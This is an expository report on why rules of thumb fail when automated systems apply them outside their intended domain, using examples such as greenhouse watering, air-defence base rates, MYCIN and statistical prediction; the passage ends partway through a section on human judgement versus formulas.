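# How rules of thumb fail when automated systems apply them outside their intended domain

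## What a rule of thumb is, and what it means to automate one

A rule of thumb, or heuristic, is a simple decision rule that ignores most of the available information but is usually good enough. People use such rules in gardening, medicine, engineering and war, mostly because working out the exact answer would take too long or cost too much. Computers now apply many of the same rules, along with others that nobody wrote down, to every case that matches their inputs. This works well while the cases resemble the ones the rule worked for. When the cases change, the system keeps producing answers in the same way, and some of them can be badly wrong.

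Gardeners have a rule that a potted plant needs water when the top couple of centimetres of soil feel dry to a finger. They can't see whether the roots have water, so they go by the surface. A *cue* is an observable sign, like the dry surface, that triggers a rule and stands in for something nobody can observe directly. This cue works well for a leafy houseplant in ordinary compost, but a cactus can sit in dry soil for weeks, and it rots if its owner waters it whenever the surface dries out.

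Mechanical engineers have a rule that when a steel bolt screws into a steel part, the threads should engage over a length of at least one bolt diameter. At that length, the bolt will normally snap before the threads strip. Engineers prefer this failure because a broken bolt is easy to notice. The rule saves the designer from calculating the shear stress in every thread, but it assumes that the two metals are about equally strong. In a soft aluminium casting, the threads can strip first, so designers commonly allow one and a half to two diameters instead.

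Each rule has an *intended domain*, the range of situations for which someone devised or checked it. For the finger test it is something like "leafy plants in pots", and for the bolt rule "steel into steel". Usually nobody writes this range down. The engineer Bill Hammack (2021) observes in a talk that a rule of thumb often has no justification other than its results. If so, the rule is justified only for the cases that produced those results. *Systems Engineering Heuristics*, an entry in the online reference work SEBoK, says that a heuristic is most useful when its users know how far it applies.

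### Koen and Wimsatt on heuristics

Two writers, an engineer and a philosopher, worked out what heuristics have in common. In *The Engineering Method and the Heuristic*, the engineer, Billy Koen, traces his interest in heuristics to an artificial intelligence course he took in the spring of 1965. The course required him to program part of Gödel's proof that no consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth. The proof shook his confidence in mathematics. The course also taught "heuristic programming", a way of writing programs without a guaranteed procedure, and Koen decided that arithmetic itself was a heuristic, though a very good one. He went on to teach that engineering design is the use of heuristics, and he set out this view in a 1985 monograph and a 2003 book.

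Koen lists four properties of a heuristic: it does not guarantee a solution, it may contradict other heuristics, it reduces the time spent searching for a solution, and its acceptance depends on the immediate context. The bolt rule has all four. It can contradict the equally accepted rule that parts should be as thin and light as possible, and a designer who meets both on one drawing decides which to follow. The dependence on context matters most once a computer applies the rule, because somebody has to judge the context, and a program can respond only to the conditions its programmers provided for.

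William Wimsatt's *Reductionism and its heuristics* (2006) is about how scientists study complex systems, but it lists six properties that he says all heuristics share. Some overlap with Koen's account. Heuristics carry no guarantee, and they use less memory, computation or other resources than the procedures they replace. Wimsatt adds that they serve particular purposes, so a heuristic made for one job may be poor at another. They also come in families, with variants adapted to different surroundings, such as a cactus grower's version of the finger test, which is to wait until the whole pot has dried out.

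Wimsatt also argues that applying a heuristic replaces the original problem with a related one that is easier to solve. The gardener wants to know whether the plant needs water, but checks a cue instead, whether the surface is dry. People then tend to forget the substitution and treat the answer to the easier question as an answer to the harder one.

His most useful claim is that a heuristic's errors are systematic. They occur in certain classes of case and, where errors can have a direction, they lean in a predictable one. So a person who understands why a rule works should be able to predict where it will fail, and perhaps see how to repair it. The bolt rule works because the two metals match in strength. If a strong bolt goes into a softer metal, the rule errs towards a weak joint, which anyone can work out in advance. The errors may also form a recognisable pattern from which an investigator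 can infer which rule was used. Wimsatt allows that chance plays some part in whether a heuristic succeeds, but denies that it is ever the full explanation.

If simple rules failed at random, the only defence would be to use fewer of them, and that would be a real loss. Dale Eikmeier (2019), in *Simplicity*, argues for them in military planning, where he thinks doctrine has grown too elaborate to use. He compares an older planning diagram with six factors, which a generation of officers can recite, with its replacement, which has nearly thirty and which he expects nobody to remember. But he also passes on a colleague's warning that users must re-examine such rules and adjust them to the individual situation, which only works if they are able to do so.

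### Coded rules and learned rules

Suppose a grower wants a computer to water a greenhouse. She puts a moisture probe in each bed and has a programmer write: if the reading falls below 20 percent, open the valve for ten minutes. This is a *coded rule*, one that people wrote into a system as an explicit condition and action. It descends from the finger test, but the programmer had to supply a threshold, a probe depth and a watering time that the finger test never specified. Whatever else the gardener took into account, such as which plant was in the pot, is gone unless somebody wrote that in too. (What people contribute when they apply a rule themselves is a large subject, and has its own section below.)

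Wimsatt noticed the same effect in the work of Douglas Lenat, an artificial intelligence researcher who had programmed heuristics for proving theorems. Lenat counted about sixty heuristics where Wimsatt saw only one, repeated with slightly different conditions. Wimsatt attributed this to how literally computers follow instructions. A programmer has to turn a person's feel for when to use a loose rule into explicit conditions, and will stop adding them at some point.

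Instead of using a programmer's rule, the grower could train a machine-learning system on two summers of photographs, each labelled with whether she watered the bed that day. The system might learn that drooping leaves go with watering and open the valve whenever leaves droop. This would be a *learned rule*, a regularity that a machine-learning system acquired from data and acts on, with no author and no stated domain. Overwatered plants also droop, but if both summers were dry, the photographs would not have shown this.

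This can be called a rule of thumb in Wimsatt's broad sense, even though nobody formulated it. For him, a heuristic is a pattern of action that succeeds often enough, in a given kind of circumstance, to justify its use. He counts the anglerfish's lure, a bait-like growth that draws smaller fish within reach, as a heuristic for catching prey. That pattern evolved without anyone stating it.

This report covers both hand-written rules and machine learning because both can fail in the same way. The system acts on a cue that stood for what mattered only in certain cases, and it keeps doing so when the cases change. An investigator trying to establish the intended domain of a hand-written rule can consult its author and perhaps some documents, but for a learned rule there is only the training data and whatever tests somebody ran.

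### Three degrees of automation

The harm a misapplied rule does depends partly on what happens between its answer and any action based on it. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish three arrangements.

- **The system advises.** The controller shows "water bed 3" on a screen, and nothing happens until the grower opens the valve.
- **The system acts unless stopped.** The controller announces that it will water bed 3 in ten minutes, and does so unless the grower cancels.
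- **The system acts alone.** The valve opens at three in the morning, and the grower finds wet soil at breakfast.

An *override* is a person's decision to set aside the rule's answer in a particular case. When the system only advises, the grower can override it just by leaving the valve shut. When it acts unless stopped, she has to notice the announcement, doubt it and press the button within ten minutes. When it acts alone, she cannot override the decision before it takes effect, though she can repair the damage or switch the system off for next time.

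Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a well-known finer scale with ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later separated four stages of a task that a designer can automate to different extents: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. All three greenhouse arrangements automate the first two stages and differ only in who chooses the action and who carries it out. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A grower who used to walk along the beds now looks at a screen, and may miss a plant that would have made her hesitate.

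Military policy makes a similar distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons classifies them more by the human operator's role than by how advanced the technology is. A "human out of the loop" system selects and engages targets with no further human intervention, whereas a human "on the loop" supervises. The boundary is less firm than these phrases suggest. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that an operator can override, so long as they can engage targets without further input.

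An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive permitted human-supervised weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided the weapons did not select people as targets. These attacks leave a supervisor the least time to step in. An override is of little use if the missile arrives first, so in such conditions a human-supervised weapon comes close to one acting alone.

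The official wording may well change. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Defining Autonomy* that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, criticizes commentators for routinely conflating "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous". The plain descriptions in the list above avoid that confusion.

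### Telling this failure from other failures

Automated systems fail for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with rules of thumb. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted a list of causes of failure from the Pentagon's directive, as first issued in 2012, that separates malfunctions, software coding errors and human error. The failure discussed here needs its own entry because an engineer who checks the code and the hardware may find nothing wrong with either.

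As a working test, a failure comes from using a rule outside its intended domain if the rule was sound for the cases its makers had in mind, the system executed it as written on correct readings, and the case was of a different kind. Wimsatt describes the second condition when he says that one may correctly apply a heuristic to correct input and still get an incorrect output.

In the greenhouse example, suppose the grower and her programmer made the 20 percent rule for tomatoes in loam, where it has worked for years. She then plants one bed with cacti in coarse grit and connects it to the same controller. Grit holds very little water, so the probe correctly reads below 20 percent nearly all the time, the valve opens again and again, and the cacti rot. The controller applied the rule correctly, but the rule failed because cacti in grit are outside its intended domain.

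The tomatoes could also die for reasons that have nothing to do with the cacti. If the programmer types "above" instead of "below", the valve opens only when the soil is already wet. This is a *programming error*, because the system did not execute the intended rule. If the code is right but a corroded probe reports 10 percent in soaked soil, the problem is a *faulty sensor*, and the second part of the test fails again, this time because the reading was wrong. The corroded probe is easy to confuse with the one in the cactus bed, but the probe in the cactus grit measures moisture correctly, and its reading just no longer indicates what the plant needs.

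Suppose instead that the programmer had set the threshold at 8 percent, which is too dry for tomatoes in loam, so the plants wilt before the valve opens. This *rule was bad even inside its domain*, so it fails the first part of the test. Finally, suppose the system works and produces the heaviest possible crop, as the grower asked, but her customers pay for flavour and find the fruit watery. She had a *wrongly chosen goal*. The rule achieved that goal with ordinary tomatoes, so no case fell outside its domain.

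Correcting the code or replacing the probe makes the system work as its makers intended. A bad threshold or a bad goal shows up in the ordinary beds, so a trial on tomatoes would have caught it, but neither the repairs nor the trial would have saved the cacti.

The test has a weak point, which is that its verdict depends on what the intended domain was. If the greenhouse had contained cacti from the start, and the grower had asked for one rule to water everything in it, then 20 percent was simply a bad rule for the job. The same dead cactus would fall under a different heading. This also gives the makers of a system an easy excuse, since after any failure they can announce that the case was never one they had in mind. An investigator therefore has to establish the domain from something other than the failure itself: the design documents, the cases on which somebody checked the rule, or the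 reason the rule worked at all. The last of these is often the best evidence, and it is where Wimsatt's claim about predictable error earns its keep. Anyone who knew why the threshold suited tomatoes in loam could have said in advance that it would not suit cacti in grit. (How to describe a domain more exactly is the business of the next section.)

Not every wrong answer needs one of these five explanations. A heuristic isn't guaranteed to be right, so the controller will sometimes water a tomato bed that could have waited. The owner accepted such errors when she chose a simple rule over a more demanding one. An investigator can learn very little from one loss in a tomato bed, but a good deal from a string of losses confined to the one bed with different soil.

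The test also doesn't settle who is to blame. Somebody connected the cactus bed, probably because the controller had worked so well on the tomatoes. In *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, Wimsatt describes the same habit among scientists, who apply a model to new cases because it did well on old ones. He lists seven ways a model can be false and treats local applicability as the mildest, since a model that holds only locally is false only when someone applies it more broadly. The same is true of rules of thumb, but applying a coded rule more broadly can take no more than plugging in another probe.

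## The intended domain and the ways a case can fall outside it

The 20 percent watering rule works well for tomatoes in loam but badly for cacti in grit. Psychologists who study simple rules hold that no rule is good or bad apart from an environment, and they call a rule *ecologically rational* when it suits the environment in which someone uses it. A rule may also suit environments outside its intended domain, but nobody has checked it there.

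### A rule and its environment

Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked on early artificial intelligence, compared the mind and the world to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, conclude that studying the mental blade alone will not explain how the scissors cut. One of their examples is organ donation. When they wrote, 28 percent of Americans were potential donors, compared with 99.9 percent of the French. They suggest that most people in both countries followed the same rule, sticking with the default. In most American states the default was not to donate, whereas in France people were donors unless they opted out.

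They also discuss a rule for predicting tennis matches: if you have heard of only one of the players, pick that one. Predictions based on the pooled recognition of tennis novices were right for 72 percent of men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, compared with 69 percent for predictions based on experts' ratings. A three-point lead in one tournament is small, but it is surprising that the novices came close at all. The rule works because people talk about winners, so it would be useless in a sport that nobody talked about.

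Calling a rule ecologically rational adds nothing if the environments it suits are defined as those in which it works. Todd and Gigerenzer's condition for the recognition rule comes close to this circularity, since they say the rule suits environments where recognition leads to the right answer more than half the time. Their condition for another rule, *take-the-best*, is more informative. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person using this rule checks cues from the most reliable to the least, stops at the first one that differs between the cities (for example, only one has a top-division football team), and ignores the rest. The rule suits environments in which some cues are much more reliable than others and the cues largely repeat one another. An analyst can measure both properties before anybody relies on the rule. Most rules have no such description, and Todd and Gigerenzer call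 the vocabulary for describing environments "woefully incomplete".

Many researchers take a more negative view of heuristics, largely because of the experiments on errors of judgement that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began publishing in the 1970s. In *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?*, Baigelenov, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read 112 papers on bias in their field and classed 71 as largely negative about human judgement and only three as balanced. The two schools disagree more about emphasis than about facts. Todd and Gigerenzer accept that people go wrong when someone leads them to use a rule in an unsuitable environment, and an experiment designed to produce errors can do this.

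### Why ignoring information can improve a prediction

A simple rule saves effort. Less obviously, it can also predict better than a method that uses more information, even when that information takes no effort to get. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) explains this with a standard result from statistics.

They took London's mean daily temperatures for 2000, drew random samples of thirty readings, and fitted polynomial curves to each sample. A polynomial's degree limits how many bends it can have, so a curve of degree 3 has at most two and one of degree 12 has at most eleven. The more bends they allowed, the closer the curve came to the thirty readings. But curves of degree 4 best predicted the temperature on other days of the year, and raising the degree further tended to make the predictions worse. The more flexible curves were fitting chance features of the sample, such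 as one warm day in February.

Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is the distance between the true pattern and the average of all the curves that a method would fit to different samples. *Variance* measures how widely the individual curves scatter around that average. *Noise* is the variation in the data that no curve could predict. A simple method usually has more bias and less variance because its curves can't bend enough to follow either the true pattern or the accidents of a particular sample.

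Suppose a stiff curve is off by 2 degrees on average and its predictions have a variance of 1. Leaving out noise, its expected squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. A flexible curve with no bias and a variance of 9 has an error of 9, so the stiff curve predicts better. With ten times as many readings, the variances fall to roughly a tenth, the errors become 4.1 and 0.9, and the flexible curve predicts better. The description of a rule's domain should therefore include the amount of data available. A simple rule chosen when records were scarce may be the wrong choice ten years later because there are more records, even if nothing else has changed.

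Gigerenzer and Brighton report that take-the-best predicted new cases better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method, on average across twenty data sets, although regression fitted the known cases better. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression. They also describe a study that compared fourteen sophisticated investment methods with the rule of dividing money equally among the available funds. The simple rule ranked first on one measure, second on another and fifth on a third, and none of the fourteen methods consistently earned better returns.

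They describe every such rule as a bet on the environment and show that the bet can fail. In two artificial environments, they compared take-the-best with a version that allowed for connections between cues. Take-the-best did worse where the cues were unrelated to each other and better where every cue was closely tied to the answer. Variance explained nearly all of the difference in both environments, so checking only that take-the-best was unbiased would not have shown which environment suited it.

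In the twenty comparisons, the researchers fitted each method to part of a data set and tested it on the rest, so the new cases came from the same source as the old ones. The results are a good reason to use simple rules inside their domain, but they don't show that the rules will work on cases from a different source. Gigerenzer and Brighton mention that experienced retail managers write off any customer who has bought nothing for nine months, a rule that predicted better than a much more elaborate model. If a firm that sells boilers used the same rule, it would write off nearly all its customers, because people rarely buy boilers.

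### Lenat's curve

Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, suggests plotting a rule's usefulness on a graph, with the possible tasks along the horizontal axis. Typically, the curve is above zero over some range of tasks. On either side of that range it often drops below zero, where using the rule is worse than doing without it. Further out, it returns to zero because the rule is never used.

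His main example is the advice to draw a diagram when guessing whether a mathematical conjecture is true. This works very well in geometry. In real analysis, which deals with functions in general, it misleads, because any function a person draws will probably be smooth, and the diagram will suggest properties that functions in general don't have. In logic there is little to draw, so the advice wastes some time but does no other harm. Another of his examples is the rule to catch a falling object, which injures people every year when the object is a hot iron.

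On this picture, the dangerous cases lie close to the domain, because they look enough like the right ones to trigger the rule. A gardener may well do a finger test on a cactus, but she will never do one on a bicycle. Cases farther out are harmless only if no person or system applies the rule to them. A moisture controller opens the valve for whatever its probe is stuck in, including a bucket of sand, so a coded rule may have no harmless outer region unless a programmer gave it one.

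Lenat had seen a decline of this kind in his own program, AM, which invented mathematical concepts. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics for finding more. Of the first 200 concepts it added, 125 (62.5 percent) were acceptable, but only 29 of the next 300 were. By then AM had moved on from sets to numbers and was still using heuristics meant for sets. One concept it produced was the class of numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat attributed the decline to the lack of heuristics for the new subject. That is plausible, but AM may also have used up the easy discoveries, and adding one suitable heuristic by hand raised the success rate for later concepts only from 9 to 11 percent.

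Lenat drew two lessons from the curve. The first is to narrow the rule's condition, for example to "if the conjecture is in geometry, draw a diagram". This removes the harmful region if the new condition falls in the right place, but otherwise it removes some of the useful region. The second is to put more effort into checking whether the rule applies where the curve falls steeply, because a slightly unsuitable case does great harm there. Where the decline is gentle, there is little point in checking. Lenat acknowledges that the graph is mostly a metaphor, since its shape depends on how one orders the tasks along the axis and the data needed to draw it almost never exist.

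### Five ways out

The curve has one horizontal axis, but a case can fall outside a domain in several ways. Five are worth separating because a test that detects one may miss the others.

1. A value leaves the range for which someone calibrated the rule.
2. The cue stops tracking what it stood for.
3. The base rate changes, that is, how common the thing the rule looks for is among the cases it meets.
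4. The costs of the two kinds of error change.
5. Decisions stop being independent, because many copies of the rule act together or because people adapt to it.

Real systems have failed in these ways, sometimes in several at once, and later sections describe military, engineering and administrative cases. Simpler examples are enough to define each kind of failure.

Savers estimate how many years it takes for money to double by dividing 72 by the percentage interest rate. At 8 percent the rule gives 9 years, which is correct to within a few days. At 100 percent a year it gives about eight and a half months, but the true answer is one year. Here *the value has left the calibrated range*. Of the five ways, this is usually the easiest to detect, because the interest rate is available to the system and a programmer who knows the range can have the system check the rate against it.

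The second kind is harder to spot. Suppose a program applies the recognition rule by estimating the sizes of towns from how often newspapers mention them. It will do reasonably well until it comes to Chernobyl. The count is correct, and no higher than the counts for many large cities, but the mentions come from a nuclear accident, so the cue no longer tracks population. Todd and Gigerenzer say that few people make this mistake when they know why they have heard of a place. The program has no input for why a town is famous, so inspecting the count won't reveal the problem.

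### When the base rate changes

Suppose that an air-defence rule flags 95 percent of hostile objects and 5 percent of friendly ones. Its operators want to know something slightly different, namely how likely a flagged object is to be hostile. That depends on how many hostile objects there are to begin with. If *h* is the hostile share of all the objects the radar picks up, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(hostile, given a flag) = 0.95*h* / (0.95*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*))

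The numerator is the share of all objects that are hostile and flagged. The denominator is the share of all objects that are flagged, whether hostile or friendly. If half the objects are hostile, the share of flagged objects that are hostile is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025), or 95 percent. If 1 percent are hostile, it is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16 percent. Here is the same calculation in whole numbers, for 100,000 objects.

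| Hostile share | Hostile objects flagged | Friendly objects flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

In every row, the rule correctly classifies 95 percent of hostile objects and 95 percent of friendly ones, so its overall accuracy is always 95 percent. An engineer who monitored only that figure could not distinguish war from peacetime. An operator would not see anything odd about a flagged object either, because the difference is in all the other objects.

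The share of hostile objects also affects how far a missing flag can be trusted. If half the objects are hostile, one unflagged object in twenty is an attacker. If 1 percent are hostile, about one in 1,900 is. So as attackers become rarer, flags become less reliable and missing flags become more reliable.

Bornmann and Marewski (2019), in *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics*, describe a three-question rule for deciding which patients should go to a coronary care unit. A patient with a certain change in the electrocardiogram goes there at once. Otherwise, a patient whose chief complaint is not chest pain goes to an ordinary bed, and one whose chief complaint is chest pain goes to the unit if any of five other signs is present. This rule can work better than a statistical instrument that many doctors find complicated, but they add that its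 users must specify the patient population, because the same rule may give different results where the disease is more or less common.

The calculation above assumes that the 95 and 5 percent stay fixed, which may overstate the rule's accuracy. When attackers become rare, the friendly traffic often changes too, perhaps from military transports to airliners and private planes, and this can weaken the cue just as the base rate falls. If the rule flags 10 percent of the new traffic instead of 5, then at a base rate of 1 percent fewer than 9 percent of its flags are right.

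### When the costs change

A 16 percent chance that an object is hostile does not settle what to do about it. Call the probability *p*. If the system acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). If it holds back, the expected cost is *p* × C(miss). Both costs are measured against what the right decision would have led to, so right decisions cost nothing. Acting is the cheaper choice when

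(1 − *p*) × C(false alarm) < *p* × C(miss)

and rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Suppose first that a missed attacker does 100 units of harm, and that a flag only sounds a siren, which gives the crew enough warning to save themselves. A false alarm does 5 units of harm in lost sleep. The threshold for sounding the siren is then 5/105, or about 5 percent. A flag that is right 16 percent of the time is well above that, so the siren should sound.

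Suppose the same flag is connected to a gun. A false alarm now destroys a friendly aircraft, a loss we can put at 1,000 units. The threshold rises to 1,000/1,100, or about 91 percent, so the gun must not fire when a flagged object has only a 16 percent chance of being hostile. The radar, the rule and the traffic are unchanged, but *a false alarm does more harm* because the flag now leads to a different action. In a war where half the objects were hostile, that chance would be 95 percent, just enough to justify firing.

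The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of the two harms matters. At 16 percent, acting is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 5.2 times as bad as a false alarm. People may reasonably refuse to put a price on an airliner, but any system that acts on a flag has some such threshold. Its makers set it when they chose the action, even if they never discussed the harms or calculated the threshold.

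### When decisions stop being independent

The threshold treats each decision as separate, with its own consequences. This assumption holds for the first few sirens. By the fiftieth false alarm, the crew have stopped getting out of bed, so the siren no longer protects them.

Bornmann and Marewski mention a similar problem in hospitals, where some doctors play it safe by sending every patient with suspected heart trouble to the coronary unit. This may be sensible for one patient when a bed is free, but if all the doctors follow the same rule, the unit fills up with people who don't need it.

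*Copies of a rule can also fail together.* Suppose a thousand greenhouses each have a controller that fails on one night in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about ten greenhouses fail on a typical night and more than thirty almost never do, so a repair firm with thirty vans can cope. If all the controllers use the same weather forecast and fail whenever it is wrong, there are no failures on ninety-nine nights and a thousand on the hundredth. The average is ten a night either way, and a trial on a single greenhouse would show the same 1 percent failure rate in both cases.

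The other form of dependence arises when *people adapt to the rule*. Universities often judge researchers by how many other papers cite their work. Bornmann and Marewski list several criticisms of this practice, including that researchers form circles whose members cite each other as a courtesy. The citation count then stops tracking the quality of the work, as in the Chernobyl example, but here the rule itself caused the change. Testing the rule on records from before it was used would not have revealed this, because people had no reason to adapt yet.

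Using a rule can change the conditions it depends on, even when nobody is cheating. Todd and Gigerenzer point out that drivers who choose parking spaces by a simple rule create the pattern of free and occupied spaces that later drivers have to search. If an app sent every driver to the same "usually free" street, that street would soon stop being usually free.

### Finding the edge

Sometimes we can work out the limits of a rule in advance by comparing it with a better theory. The exact formula for compound interest shows how far off the rule of 72 is at any interest rate. Lenat gives the larger example of Newton's mechanics, which physicists know is only approximately true. Relativity gives the size of the error, so an engineer can confirm that it is negligible for a bridge.

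Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", meaning rules that would have helped if people had had them sooner. Expecting them to help in future means assuming that similar situations call for similar actions and that the world doesn't change too quickly. Those assumptions are often right, but a record of past successes can't show where they stop being right. A rule that has worked a thousand times without failing probably fails in fewer than 0.3 percent of cases, since a higher failure rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. But this estimate applies only to further cases from the same mixture. It gives no information about kinds of cases missing from the thousand, such as cacti if the rule is about plants.

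People therefore know the domain of such a rule mainly from the places where it has worked, and they usually discover its limits by applying it outside them. These mistakes can do little harm. Fielders catch a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, and Gigerenzer and Brighton note that this works only once the ball is well up in the air. Just after the hit, a fielder has to run so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate instead. A player who uses the wrong version drops a few catches in practice and learns the difference. Nobody can learn the limits of an air-defence rule through such harmless mistakes. Lenat advised checking hardest where usefulness falls most steeply, but finding out how steeply it falls generally requires applying the rule to some cases outside its domain.

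## What people add when they apply a rule, and what coding it removes

A couple going on holiday ask a neighbour to water every pot whose soil feels dry. One pot holds a plastic fern, and another holds a cactus labelled "no water until spring". The neighbour waters neither, although the instruction covers both. A controller with a moisture probe in each pot would water both.

Cases like this suggest an argument that a simple rule can get worse when somebody automates it. The argument has four premises.

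1. The accuracy of a rule of thumb depends on conditions that nobody wrote down.
2. People who apply the rule often notice when those conditions fail.
3. A coded rule can respond only to what its inputs carry.
4. A person who supervises the system does not reliably put back what coding removed.

If all four premises are true, a rule can do worse when a machine applies it than when the people it was copied from do. The premises about unwritten conditions and about inputs are hard to dispute. The other two are claims about how people behave. Psychologists have tested both and found that people do less well than the story of the neighbour suggests.

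### Rules that stay open to their purpose

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's distinction between a rule and its purpose explains what the neighbour did. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) describes rules as generalisations that rarely match the purpose behind them exactly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible people off the road, but it admits some reckless adults and excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule shuts out a well-behaved guide dog and does not cover bears or pigs.

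People can treat such a mismatch in two ways. If they treat the rule as *transparent*, they follow its purpose when the wording and the purpose conflict. Schauer defines a rule of thumb as a rule treated this way. If they treat the rule as *entrenched*, its wording gives them a reason to act even when following it defeats the purpose. A waiter who lets the guide dog in treats the rule as transparent, and one who turns it away because the rule covers all dogs treats it as entrenched. Schauer says these are the extremes of a scale and that most real decisions fall between them.

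By this definition, the finger test is a rule of thumb only while the gardener is willing to ignore it. Once a programmer codes it, it is about as entrenched as a rule can be. Even the strict waiter could feel foolish and fetch the manager, but the controller opens the valve regardless. Legislators sometimes have good reasons to entrench a rule, but nobody considered whether to entrench the watering rule. It became entrenched as a side effect of writing the program.

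A person can treat a rule as transparent without checking its purpose every time, which would take as long as having no rule. Schauer suggests that American judges follow an established legal rule unless another consideration obviously intrudes. They stay open to exceptions without searching for them, which he calls taking a "peek". The neighbour did much the same when she saw the plastic leaves on her way to the soil, without examining each pot for reasons to leave it dry. This check takes almost no effort, and it works because a person notices far more than the rule mentions.

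### Why nobody can finish the list of conditions

Programmers should certainly write some of the conditions into the rule, such as exceptions for plastic plants or for cacti in winter. But Schauer points out that even when a rule seems to fit its purpose perfectly, a circumstance may arise that its makers could not have imagined.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, ran into the same difficulty, which he called the *qualification problem*, when he tried to describe everyday actions in logic. In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, he considered what must be true for someone to cross a river in a rowing boat. There must be oars and rowlocks, they must be unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can add more conditions. People who row across rivers notice a missing oar without going through such a list.

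McCarthy's partial solution was a kind of reasoning in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Ordinary mathematical logic doesn't allow this, since whatever follows from a set of facts still follows when you add more. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives an example. If you know that McCarthy has a car, you may decide to ask him for a lift. You drop the idea if you then hear that the car is being repaired, and take it up again if you hear that it will be ready in half an hour.

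Circumscription is a formal way of assuming that a case is normal unless the known facts make it an exception. A programmer can state that birds fly and later add exceptions for penguins, ostriches and birds that have lost certain feathers, without rewriting anything. McCarthy expected the additions to continue, including "exceptions to the exceptions". The method makes exceptions easy to add, but someone still has to think of each one, and the system still needs input showing that a particular bird is a penguin.

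### MYCIN and the cholera patient

McCarthy's main example of a program without common sense was MYCIN, which researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It collected information on the patient's symptoms, the suspected bacteria, the sites of infection and the laboratory results, matched its coded rules against the facts in its database, and recommended antibiotics. On the cases it was built for, it scored higher than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as high as specialists who had to answer in the same way.

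For a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy observes that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, which continues while the antibiotic works.

MYCIN's data structures could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. MYCIN also did not predict how a treatment would affect the patient, because the doctors who supplied its rules had already considered those effects for the infections they had in mind. The program therefore could not represent a patient dying while the treatment was succeeding.

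As on Lenat's curve, a case further from MYCIN's domain could be safer. Researchers identified the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and a physician who typed in its name got the reply "unrecognized response". This was annoying, but it made clear that she had to look elsewhere. Cholera was more dangerous because the program recognised the name and produced advice that looked like all its other advice.

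McCarthy was fairly relaxed about the example because he assumed that any physician would know the diarrhoea needed treatment. He told a questioner that the physician using MYCIN is supposed to supply the common sense. The experts he consulted disagreed about whether that was good enough. Some thought MYCIN was far from usable because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that this view came partly from programmers' habit of regarding their users as idiots. In an earlier draft, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), he wrote that until programs have common sense, a human will have to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation.

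More inputs would help. A programmer could have given MYCIN a field for dehydration, and a present-day language model, trained on a great deal of medical text, would very probably mention fluids without being asked. But a coded rule always considers a limited set of facts. McCarthy notes in *Concepts of Logical AI* that in most formal AI systems, a person decides what to take into account before building the system. Anything left out at that stage can't affect the answer, however obvious it is to someone at the bedside.

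### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a person noticing something a formula leaves out. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with the formula's prediction. Broken legs are too rare to have been included in the formula, but a person can take one into account the first time it comes up.

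Meehl offered the broken-leg example as a concession, because most of his evidence pointed the other way. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained people's predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a patient would recover. In all but one, the formula did as well as the people or better. He came to think that clinicians saw exceptions like the broken leg far more often than they actually occurred.

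Robyn Dawes showed that even a crude formula can predict better than people do. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he put the cues on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. One comparison used the ratings that teachers later gave graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The equal-weight sum had a correlation of 0.48. In another comparison, people predicting students' grades averaged 0.33, and the equal-weight sum reached 0.60.

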